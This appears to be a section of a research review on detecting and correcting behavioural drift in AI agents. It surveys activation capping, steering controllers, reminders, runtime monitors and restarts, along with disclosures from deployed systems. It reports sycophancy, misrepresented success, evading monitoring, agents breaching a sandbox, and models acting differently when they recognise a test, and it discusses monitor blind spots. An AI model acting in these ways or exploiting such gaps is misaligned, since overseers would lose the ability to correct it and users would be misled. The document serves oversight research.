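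| Zhou and colleagues, version with questions | 30 healthy examples | Outputs | $1.64 to $13.59 per stream | Within the limit in nearly all simulations | Faster than most fixed monitors | New examples for each deployment |
| *Agent Drift* | First 20 interactions | Full logs of all agents | Not measured | Not measured | Simulated only | Not tested |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Average of 50 to 500 approved runs | Written reasoning | One embedding per run | 0 of 10 simulated agents | 7 of 7 simulated agents | New reference after every model update |

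## Experiments on correcting drift during a run

Once a monitor has raised an alarm, an operator can correct the agent through its activations, its context or its actions. Changing activations as the model processes text requires access to the model's internals. Anyone who runs the scaffold can add text to the context, or block, undo or restart the agent's actions.

A disturbance observer cancels a disturbance by estimating it and subtracting the estimate from the next command. Most corrections for agents are simpler. Some limit behavior by keeping a quantity within bounds or refusing certain actions. Others remind the agent of its task or restart it from an earlier step.

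Suppose a healthy agent would score 7 on some measure of good behavior, and a disturbance lowers the score to 3. An observer estimates the disturbance at −4 and restores the score to 7. A limiter with a floor of 5 raises the score only to 5, and would do nothing if the disturbance had lowered the score to 6. But the limiter needs only a floor, while the observer needs a reference that predicts the healthy score.

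### The assistant axis

The most thorough study of correcting drift through activations is by Lu and colleagues, who introduced the assistant axis. To find it, they had a language model generate 275 roles, from reviewer and engineer to ghost and leviathan, with five system prompts for each. The tested model then answered, under each prompt, 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role.

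A judge model sorted the answers by how fully the tested model had taken on the role. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations separately over full and partial role-play, which gave up to two vectors per role. They made another vector from 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself. The assistant axis is this vector minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. It resembles the direction along which the role vectors differ most, so the contrast between assistant and character seems to be a major feature of how these models represent roles.

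Lu and colleagues then tracked the models' positions on the axis during conversations with users simulated by other language models. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. The models stayed in their normal range when helping with code or writing, but moved far toward the role-play end in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

The content of the user's latest message predicted the model's next position well, with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77. It hardly predicted the change from the previous turn ($R^2$ of 0.10), because the change also depends on the model's previous position, about which the message contains little information. Like the experiments on long contexts, these results suggest that models respond to recent input more than they accumulate drift. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B had agreed to play a broker of insider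 information. A series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back into its normal range without any intervention, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. Drift can still build up over a conversation, however, because users write their messages in response to the model's.

Harmful answers are more likely when the model is far from the assistant end of the axis, but the correlation is only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual character but not which character it has moved toward. A monitor that uses only this axis therefore can't distinguish the roles "angel" and "demon", which are about equally far from the assistant end, even though the demon gives more harmful answers.

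### Capping the activations

To correct the drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor under the model's position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer, $v$ the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ the floor. The position is the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$, and the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h + \max\big(\tau - \langle h, v\rangle,\; 0\big)\,v$$

If the projection is 3 and the floor is 5, the rule adds 2 along the axis. If the projection is 6, the rule changes nothing. The rule never changes the parts of $h$ at right angles to the axis, which include the difference between an angel persona and a demon persona.

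The best floor was the 25th percentile of the projections in 912,000 role-play and ordinary answers. Capping a single layer had little effect, so Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers at every token. They tested the method on 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by giving the model a persona. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

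These results probably overstate the benefit of capping somewhat, because Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the layers and the floor. The prompts are also deliberate attacks, while the evidence on drift that arises naturally comes from replaying a few conversations. In one, a user was withdrawing from other people, and Qwen had promised to be their companion forever. With capping, Qwen still offered support but encouraged the user to seek contact with others. Lu and colleagues did not test capping on agents that use tools over hundreds of steps.

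Capping is a limiter, although it resembles cancelling in that it adds back exactly the shortfall it measures. It measures that shortfall from a fixed floor, not from a prediction of what a healthy model would do in the same situation. If a user asks for a story told by a pirate, the model ought to move away from the assistant end, but capping pushes it back anyway. An observer whose reference predicted that move would not correct it.

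Capping probably also corrects many healthy answers slightly. The floor is close to the model's average position when it answers as itself, so if its answers scatter evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the floor. Yoo and colleagues found that thresholds calibrated on English don't fit other languages, so the problem could be worse there. If typical answers in a language fall below the English floor, capping would alter even those.

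Ding and colleagues tested whether restoring the measurement also restores the behavior. After a long coding session had changed how Qwen answered questions about itself, they pushed its activations back along the assistant axis in steps. The projection recovered smoothly, but a judge's score for assistant-like answers did not, and at the strongest push it was 0.24 points lower on a scale from 0 to 3. This is a weaker test of capping than it appears, because they steered only one layer and didn't check whether the steering had damaged the model's writing, which could also lower the score. Still, an operator watching only the projection would have concluded that the correction had worked.

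### Feedback across layers

Steering is the more common way to change activations. A developer collects texts that show a wanted behavior and texts that show its opposite, subtracts the model's average activations on the second set from those on the first, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that this amounts to the simplest kind of feedback controller, whose correction is proportional to the error. Such controllers leave some error permanently uncorrected when there is a steady disturbance.

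The standard remedy in industry is a PID controller, which adds two terms. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the correction at layer $k$ as

$$u_k = g_P\,r_k + g_I\,(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1}) + g_D\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

where $r_k$ is the remaining difference between the wanted and unwanted averages at that layer, and $g_P$, $g_I$ and $g_D$ are the gains of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. The proportional term responds to the current error. The integral term adds up the errors from earlier layers, so a small error that persists leads to a growing correction. The derivative term responds to the change since the last layer and eases off when the error is already shrinking fast, which reduces overshoot. If the errors at three successive layers are 4, 3 and 2, and the gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the correction at the third layer is $2 + 0.7 - 0.05 = 2.65$.

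Of the methods tested on language models, this one has the strongest theoretical support for cancelling a disturbance. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, when the loop is stable, the integral term exactly cancels the matched part of the disturbance, which acts through the same channel as the correction. The unmatched part remains. The integral term's accumulated sum replaces the observer's estimate of the disturbance.

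However, the disturbance in this theorem comes from differences between prompts, not from drift during deployment, and it acts as the activations pass from one layer to the next within a single pass through the model. Nguyen and colleagues also calculate the corrections in advance, from averages over example texts, so the method has no feedback from one step of a run to the next. The agent would get the same corrections at step 200 as at step 1, whatever it had done in between.

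PID steering works well at reducing toxic output. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, a classifier rated 4.2 percent of Gemma 2 2B's continuations as toxic without steering and 0.5 percent with PID steering. For Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 5.8 to 0.7 percent. The best earlier method reached 0.7 percent for Gemma and 1.2 percent for Llama, so PID steering's advantage over it was modest given standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points across runs. With PID steering, scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama, and both models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

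*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) adds a nominal model, which PID steering lacks. The method approximates each layer by a linear function and uses these functions to calculate corrections to the current activations, so the corrections do depend on what the model is processing. But the loop again runs across layers, and the method doesn't estimate a disturbance.

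### Feedback across tokens

A correction for drift needs a loop that runs over time. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, built one that runs from token to token. At each token, their controller measures how well the activations match a wanted behavior and calculates the shortfall $e_t$ from a target. It also keeps a running average:

$$\bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta\, e_t$$

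The controller is more likely to steer a token when the current and average shortfalls are larger. The strength of the steering is fixed, and only its frequency changes. Including the average makes the controller respond more to a lasting deviation than to a brief one.

This is the same updating rule as in the disturbance observer, with $\beta$ as the gain, but it averages the deviation instead of the residual. In the earlier worked example, where $x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) + u(t) + 0.2$, $x$ rises to 2 without correction. If the controller subtracts 0.3 times a running average of $x$, then $x$ settles at 0.5, because the correction would fade if the deviation did. A disturbance observer brings $x$ to zero. It accounts for its own past corrections when calculating the residual, so its estimate of the disturbance stays at 0.2 after the deviation has gone. Eshraghi and colleagues prove, under a simplified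 linear model, that their controller also reduces a deviation without cancelling it. A higher gain on the average shrinks the remaining offset but can't remove it.

Its main benefit is that it does less damage. Eshraghi and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. With steering against toxicity, Gemma's answers to ordinary instructions had the following perplexities:

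| Tokens steered | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0 |
| About half, chosen by the controller | 23.9 |
| About half, chosen at random | 30.2 |
| All | 41.2 |

In separate tests that steered text toward fear or sadness, steering about half the tokens achieved 89 to 92 percent of the full effect. These tests changed the tone of short passages, and nobody has shown that such a controller could keep a coding agent out of a folder. Research in robotics is somewhat encouraging. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that constant changes to the activations of robot-control models often make robots worse at their tasks, because the changes don't adapt to the state of the environment. The paper's controller adjusts these changes at every time step toward a target, such as a given height.

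### Side effects of steering

Steering a model toward one behavior usually changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the rest in three open-weight models. The effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering one behavior could strengthen a second, while steering the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23 percent of these effects, so a developer can't rule out a side effect just because two directions look unrelated. The paper also presents a method for forecasting side effects before deployment.

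Stronger steering generally has stronger side effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) frames the developer's problem as finding the largest change in behavior within a fixed limit on lost capability. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods on eleven kinds of side effects, with a plain instruction in the prompt as a baseline. Some steering methods did better than the instruction on particular measures, but none had a better overall trade-off between the wanted effect and side effects. Operators who can't access a model's activations may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than they expect.

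### Corrections through the context

The simplest correction through the context is a reminder. Ding and colleagues tested one on 23 models that had each read the transcript of a long coding session. Many of the models then answered personal questions less like an assistant. For example, a model asked about its favorite programming language might name Python instead of replying that it has no preferences. Seventeen of the models shifted by at least 0.3 points on the scale from 0 to 3. Across a larger set of 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first measurement and didn't grow, though its size and even its direction depended on which model acted as judge.

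The scaffold inserts the reminder once, as an exchange of about 78 tokens. It states that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and shows a reply consisting of a single command. Scores rose nearly to the maximum for almost all the models. This is less impressive than it sounds because the reminder comes close to specifying the answer that the judge scores highly.

A second test, on Claude Sonnet 5, avoided this problem. It used four strict output formats that the reminder doesn't mention. The model followed the format in 82 percent of cases without the reminder and in 90 percent with it. A placebo exchange with the same structure but no reference to the model's identity achieved 89 percent, so any short, orderly exchange seems to help. The effect also faded, with compliance falling from 95 percent right after the reminder to 85 percent after another 100 messages. A scaffold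 would have to repeat the reminder, as in the tests of goal reminders described earlier, and each repetition takes up context.

A monitor can also trigger a reminder, and the reminder's wording then matters a good deal. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) detects when a coding agent is drifting from the user's standing instructions and puts an alert into its context. In a test of 120 cases, the alerts made the agent significantly better at not inventing earlier agreements with the user, but had no significant effect on the other three behaviors. The agent got slightly worse at one of these, refusing destructive commands. The paper suggests that the alert may have prompted the bad behavior by describing it, though the decline may be due to chance. If this explanation is right, the correction had the wrong sign, the same error that made a disturbance observer's estimate grow without limit in the worked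 example.

*Gubernaut* varies the correction with a running estimate, as an observer does. After each message, a small model rates the user's intensity $I$ from 0 to 1 and the tone $v$ from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). The controller then updates a number that it calls arousal:

$$\text{arousal} \leftarrow \text{arousal} + g\,I\,\max(0, -v) - d$$

where $g$ is a gain and $d$ a constant decay, and the result stays between fixed limits. Repeated hostility raises arousal, while an excited but friendly message adds nothing. When arousal is high, the controller instructs the agent to respond to the evidence and not mirror the hostility, and it makes the agent's choice of words less random. Once the user calms down, the controller tells the agent to start afresh.

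Four models each wrote replies under this control, and the same four models judged them. The controlled replies were calmer in 15 of the 16 pairings of writer and judge, significantly so in 13. But the baseline was a model with only a plain assistant prompt. A fixed instruction to stay calm might have worked equally well, and *Gubernaut* leaves that comparison to later work. The controller measures the user's messages, not the agent's replies, so it would miss an agent that became hostile without provocation. It also can't tell whether its last instruction had any effect, which is information an observer depends on.

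### A monitor for programming agents

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* presents LivePlan, which checks each action before the agent takes it. The agent's instructions divide fixing a software bug into phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a patch and validate it. When the agent proposes an action, a program provisionally adds it to two records of the run. One is a graph in which each distinct action or thought is a point and arrows show their order. An arrow back to an earlier point means the agent is repeating itself, and repeated cycles mean it is stuck in a loop. The other record is the sequence of phases, which shows whether the agent has skipped a phase or spent more than seven steps in a row on one.

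LivePlan's response depends on the fault. If the agent is looping or about to skip a phase, LivePlan blocks the action and gives advice instead, up to five times in a row. If the agent is slow or repeats an action once, LivePlan allows the action and adds advice for the next step. The advice is either a preset message or, at most once every five steps, a suggestion from a stronger language model that is given the bug report and the recent steps.

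The table gives the share of bugs that agents fixed on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues. Two columns show partial versions, one that uses only preset messages and one that drops the monitor and consults the stronger model every five steps.

| Agent's model | No correction | Preset messages only | Advisor every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
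| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The gains are large for a method that adds about $0.08 per bug, but much of the help probably comes from the stronger model's knowledge of how to fix the bug. The preset messages are a better test of drift correction itself, and they helped much less. On the bugs where two uncorrected runs had the same outcome, preset messages raised the three agents' success rates by 0.5, 3.8 and 0 percentage points, while the full system raised them by 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4. All three agents use models well behind the best of late 2026, and the strongest of the three gained the least.

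LivePlan consulted its advisor in 83 to 94 percent of these runs. MiniMax-M2.5 could fix more than half of the bugs alone, so at least two-thirds of the bugs it could already fix must have triggered advice. This false-alarm rate would be far too high for an automatic correction, but it did little harm here because the agent can ignore advice. With LivePlan, the three agents failed on 2, 2 and 7 bugs that they had fixed without it, which is surprisingly few given that two uncorrected runs had different outcomes on 12 to 20 percent of bugs. Consulting the advisor every five steps led to 16, 11 and 17 such failures.

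More ambitious advice can do more harm. The same experiments tested SAGE, an earlier method in which a stronger model reads a finished run, writes a new plan and restarts the agent. Overall, SAGE made two of the three agents worse. In one case the plan was to work in a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never produced a patch, although it had fixed the bug in its original run.

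LivePlan limits the agent by refusing some actions and reminds it by giving advice. It doesn't estimate a deviation that it could cancel, and the agent has to work out the correction.

### Restarting, and what can't be undone

Restarting removes part of the run instead of adding something to it, so the operator has to know where the drift began and what the agent has changed since. El Hamraoui and colleagues call the starting point the onset and define it by comparison with every faithful run of the task. If the scaffold restarts from a step after the onset, the cause of the drift may still be in the context, and if it restarts from a much earlier step, it discards good work.

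They call a write operation irreversible if, at the time of recovery, the agent cannot restore the previous state with the information it has. By this definition, the same action can be reversible in one run and irreversible in another. For example, deleting a file is reversible if the agent can reach a copy. Some actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible regardless of what the agent knows.

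El Hamraoui and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the agent only read while it was drifting and the cause was a passing mistake, restarting it is enough. If the cause is still there, like the poisoned document in the earlier example, the restarted agent also needs a warning. If the agent wrote anything while drifting, somebody also has to repair the effects on the outside world.

The recovery module is a small language model trained for this job. An external detector flags the point where drift may have begun, and the module works backward from there. It judges whether each step served the task, lists any writes and looks up whether they can be undone. When several steps in a row seem to have served the task, it stops and chooses either to restart or to hand the case to a person.

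They tested the module on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, by planting an instruction that sent the agent off to do something else. Without recovery, the agent completed none of the tasks:

| Agent and cause of drift | No drift | Trained small model | Larger model in the same role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, passing cause | 35% | 28% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, lasting cause | 43% | 35% | 45% |
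| GPT-4o-mini, lasting cause | 20% | 8% | 13% |

With 40 tasks, differences of a few points mean little. For example, the same GPT-4o agent scored 35 percent without drift in one test and 43 percent in the other. GPT-4o-mini recovered less often, partly because it often failed to use the warning after the restart. In all of these tests, the agent had only read things while drifting. If the agent has written anything, the module hands the case to a person, even if the write is reversible, because the module can't yet undo it.

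That would make recovery labor-intensive for a coding agent. Most of its work is writing files, so a person would have to handle nearly every alarm. A scaffold that kept every edit under version control could undo those edits automatically, leaving a person to handle only the other actions, such as messages and payments. Even then, a restart discards whatever the agent did correctly after the drift began.

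A restart requires an estimate of when the deviation began, but not an estimate of its size or a model of how the agent responds to small corrections. A change detector such as CUSUM can help estimate that time, which a disturbance observer doesn't provide directly. Dubey's repairs after rollback suggest that the agent also benefits from knowing which check failed.

### When the change of plan was right

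A correction does the most harm when the agent was right to depart from the reference. One bug-fixing task in the LivePlan experiments is an example. Without correction, the agent using MiniMax-M2.5 read code until step 24 and then wrote a successful patch. With LivePlan, the rule against long searches triggered advice at step 14. The advisor correctly named all five parts of the fix, and the agent started editing, but it later undid one of its correct edits and submitted an incomplete patch. The paper fairly attributes the failure to the agent not following good advice. But the agent was doing nothing wrong at step 14, and in the uncorrected run, ten more steps of reading gave it what it needed.

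The limit of seven steps in one phase makes such mistakes likely. The limit is based on uncorrected runs, in which the longest phase averaged 5.6 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.6 when it failed. These averages are close, so many successful runs must contain a phase that exceeds the limit.

The experiments on correction hardly measure how often it reverses legitimate changes in behavior. In SWE-bench, the agent works on the same assigned bug throughout the run, and in AppWorld the new goal always comes from a planted instruction. None of the four benchmarks for activation capping includes a legitimate request for the model to play a character. A more demanding test would have the developer widen the task halfway through a run, for example by letting the coding agent edit the neighboring folder, and would count how often the correction returns the agent to the original task.

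## What is known from deployed systems

Companies that deploy agents have records of far more runs than any experiment includes, including runs in which the task legitimately changed halfway. They publish little of this data. The public evidence consists mostly of posts by OpenAI and Anthropic, some written after something had gone wrong, plus a US government report and a few studies by outside groups.

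### Two shifts in ChatGPT

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full timeline of the response. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The detection delay was about three days, and full correction came about five days after the rollout began.

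The problem came from a new set of weights, so the model itself had changed rather than drifted during a run. The fixes were consistent with this. Adding text to the system prompt quickly reduced the problem, but OpenAI had to restore the old weights to eliminate it.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. The automated tests looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction.

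The trial was a weaker check than it seemed because its measurements included thumbs-up ratings from users, and the update's training had rewarded the model for getting the same kind of ratings. Because of the selection effect described earlier, a model trained to get good ratings will tend to get them whether or not it has improved.

The other case concerns the length of a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, because the effects of safety training can weaken as a conversation grows. When a user first mentions suicide, the model may respond properly by suggesting a hotline, yet much later in the same conversation it may give a reply that the safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI does not say how often this happens or when it noticed the problem, only that it learned of it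 "over time".

Even a measured rate wouldn't prove that length was the cause. People in serious distress may have longer conversations and also raise the most difficult subjects. OpenAI mentions no control for this, such as the filler text that Ding and colleagues used.

After a later update, OpenAI put the model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95 percent, according to The Decoder. Without a figure for the earlier model, an outsider can't tell how much the update improved reliability. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces further changes meant to help the model recognize risk that emerges gradually from subtle cues.

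### Monitoring long-running agents

The most informative disclosure about agents is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). During limited internal use, a model trained to work alone for very long periods did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. In one case, the model was told to post results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and posted its results on GitHub, although its environment was supposed to block outside access.

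OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt the safeguards after concluding that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough. Each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence produces an outcome nobody would have approved. Fernandez's proof about rule checks leads to much the same conclusion.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. This is some evidence that drift grows with the length of a run, a question the controlled experiments left open. But OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't say whether the scaffold compacted the context during these runs. Compaction alone could explain the forgotten instructions.

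OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole run so far for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. A false alarm therefore delays the run but doesn't put a mistaken correction into the agent's context. OpenAI doesn't describe any estimate of how far the agent has deviated.

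OpenAI tested the system by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out. If OpenAI rated the miss as low severity for that reason, the rating reflects luck as much as the agent's behavior, because the command could have done harm if it had not timed out.

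OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It publishes no detection rate, detection delay or false-alarm rate for the monitor. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has been tuning the monitor to interrupt users less, so false alarms were evidently common enough to be a nuisance.

A monitor can detect drift only while it is running. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the monitor that OpenAI now uses to read models' written reasoning was not running at the time, but would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight. Still,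 the gap in coverage is a more basic problem than any limit on detection speed, because the delay formulas assume that the monitor receives every step.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments and expand its monitoring coverage.

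*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organization Transluce, gives an outside estimate of how often coding agents misbehave. It covers 8,600 real sessions, some from a public dataset and some from Transluce's own work. About 2 percent contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of evading monitoring. These are not rates of drift, because an agent may behave this way from the start of a session. But they suggest that the earlier calculations, which assumed 20 bad runs in 1,000 and found that most alarms would be false, were realistic.

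### Turning activations into text

Monitors that read an agent's output and written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

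Anthropic's interpretability team, described in Lindsey's update, has therefore moved toward methods that inspect activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such method, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a text description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about what the model was processing.

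Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but didn't mention this in its output. The team confirmed such findings with independent methods. These cases are relevant to adaptive deviation because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

However, the descriptions can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards a description for being faithful or even readable. According to Lindsey, Anthropic increasingly bases its production monitors on tools of this kind, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

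Such a tool would give an observer a better sensor, but someone would still have to decide what the descriptions should contain during a healthy run, which is the same problem of choosing a reference. Unlike a deviation score alone, a description could suggest why an agent has left its task.

### Predicted and observed rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the closest thing to a nominal model in published practice, a method for forecasting how a new model will behave after release. OpenAI takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. It then counts how often the new answers show each kind of unwanted behavior. After release, it counts the same behaviors in real traffic. The difference between the two counts is a residual for the traffic as a whole, not for a single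 run.

OpenAI registered predictions for 20 behaviors of GPT-5.4 Thinking in advance and made retrospective ones for other models in the series, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction is 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly tenfold. An operator who used such predictions as a reference could not treat a 50 percent rise as a sign of drift, because the predictions are often that far off even without drift. The method cannot measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

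GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real traffic and 5.1 percent of traffic simulated by replaying real conversations as an evaluation, but it classified almost all of the traditional tests that way. A reference built from replayed traffic is therefore less likely than one built from traditional tests to describe only how the model behaves when it recognizes a test.

OpenAI extended the method to agents, using 120,000 internal runs of agents based on GPT-5.4. Rerunning their tool calls on live systems would have been dangerous, so another language model simulated the tools' responses, with access to the code as it stood at the time and to a database of past calls. A second model classified runs as simulated or real. When the simulator had this extra information, the second model was wrong almost half the time, which is close to chance. When GPT-5.4 continued its own past runs, its rates of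 misbehavior were just about within the error bars of the real ones. Any nominal model should pass this check, which shows how large the residual is when nothing has changed.

The simulation covers only one response at a time, though, and each response follows a history that the older model produced. A single response won't show whether the new model tends to take conversations or coding sessions in a different direction over many steps. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but it describes multi-turn simulation as a possible area for future work.

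No operator seems to have published a running estimate of an agent's divergence from a reference policy. A company that serves its own model already has the token probabilities, so access to them can't be the main obstacle. It would still need to choose a reference for each task and pay for a second model to process every run.

### Detecting a silent change of model

Operators who use another company's model have to check for themselves whether it has changed, because they can't count on the provider to announce an update. For example, OpenAI admits that it didn't proactively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information.

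The basic test is to send a fixed set of requests at regular intervals with the same settings and compare the answers with earlier ones. If the service returns token probabilities, a few short requests may be enough. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* relies on these probabilities, although most services do not return them. Even an unchanged model may return slightly different probabilities when the same request is repeated, so the operator first has to record how much they normally vary.

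Without probabilities, the operator has to compare samples of answers, which takes many more requests. Suppose a model has always edited a forbidden file in 10 percent of test cases. An operator who accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm needs about 85 new answers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent, and about 1,900 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 12 percent. If the operator repeats this test every day, it will produce a false alarm about every three weeks, so one of the betting tests would be better.

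Repeating fixed requests can separate a changed model from drift within a run, because each request starts from a fresh context. If the answers haven't changed but agents in long sessions have started to behave differently, the cause is more likely the context or the inputs. But these tests don't show whether a change is for the worse. Before releasing the new GPT-4o, OpenAI knew that users reacted to it differently and took the difference for an improvement.

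### What to log and compare

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the standards agency NIST, collects the difficulties that practitioners face. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The workshops took place in spring 2025, so the participants' comments predate most of the agents discussed here.

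Participants said they find drift hard to detect. They asked how to establish a baseline, and said that operators then need "deviation thresholds" that trigger a review or a correction. Reliable labels for correct answers are often late, expensive or missing. Logs are scattered across a system, and some contain personal data that a company may not legally share. One participant was unsure what to do after a monitor detects an anomaly.

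Another question is how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects drift monitoring. A disturbance observer accounts for its own past corrections. An operator can do this only roughly for an agent, but a log of every reminder, block and restart would at least show which changes in behavior came right after an intervention.

Rao and colleagues document these problems but don't prescribe a procedure, and workshop participants complained that no standard exists. OpenAI recommends starting with limited, monitored use, keeping the ability to pause or roll back, and turning each observed failure into a new test. To compare runs later, an operator needs a record of each run's model version, system prompt, tool list and settings, along with every action, tool result and compaction summary. The baseline has to come from the same configuration, because most references built from past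 behavior need recalibration when the configuration changes.

It is uncertain how well any of this works. The *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on December 2, 2026, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

### What field reports can't show

Usually nobody knows when a fault in a deployed system began, whereas an experimenter who injects a fault knows the step at which it started. OpenAI could date the GPT-4o problem because it had made the change itself, but it had no such date for safeguards that weakened during long conversations. Without a starting point, an operator can report when somebody noticed a problem but not how long it took to detect.

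Missed cases are even harder to count, because a company learns of them only if something other than the monitor reveals them. OpenAI could count misses in its replay test only because it already knew that the model had misbehaved in those situations. If a monitor missed a whole category of drift, its record would look the same as if the agent had never drifted in that way.

Companies also choose what to publish. Participants in the NIST workshops pointed out that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. The terms of outside reviews limit how much they can help. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the nonprofit evaluator METR, relied solely on a report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any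 part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers can't know how often companies have used such rights to block other reviews.

A company that regularly published the same measurements couldn't select only the convenient ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three such measurements, one of which is how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do on the company's systems. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

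The missing starting points of drift are easier to supply. An operator could copy real sessions into a simulated environment like OpenAI's, remove a rule or change the goal at a known step, and count the steps until the production monitor raises an alarm. Running unaltered copies too would give the false-alarm rate.
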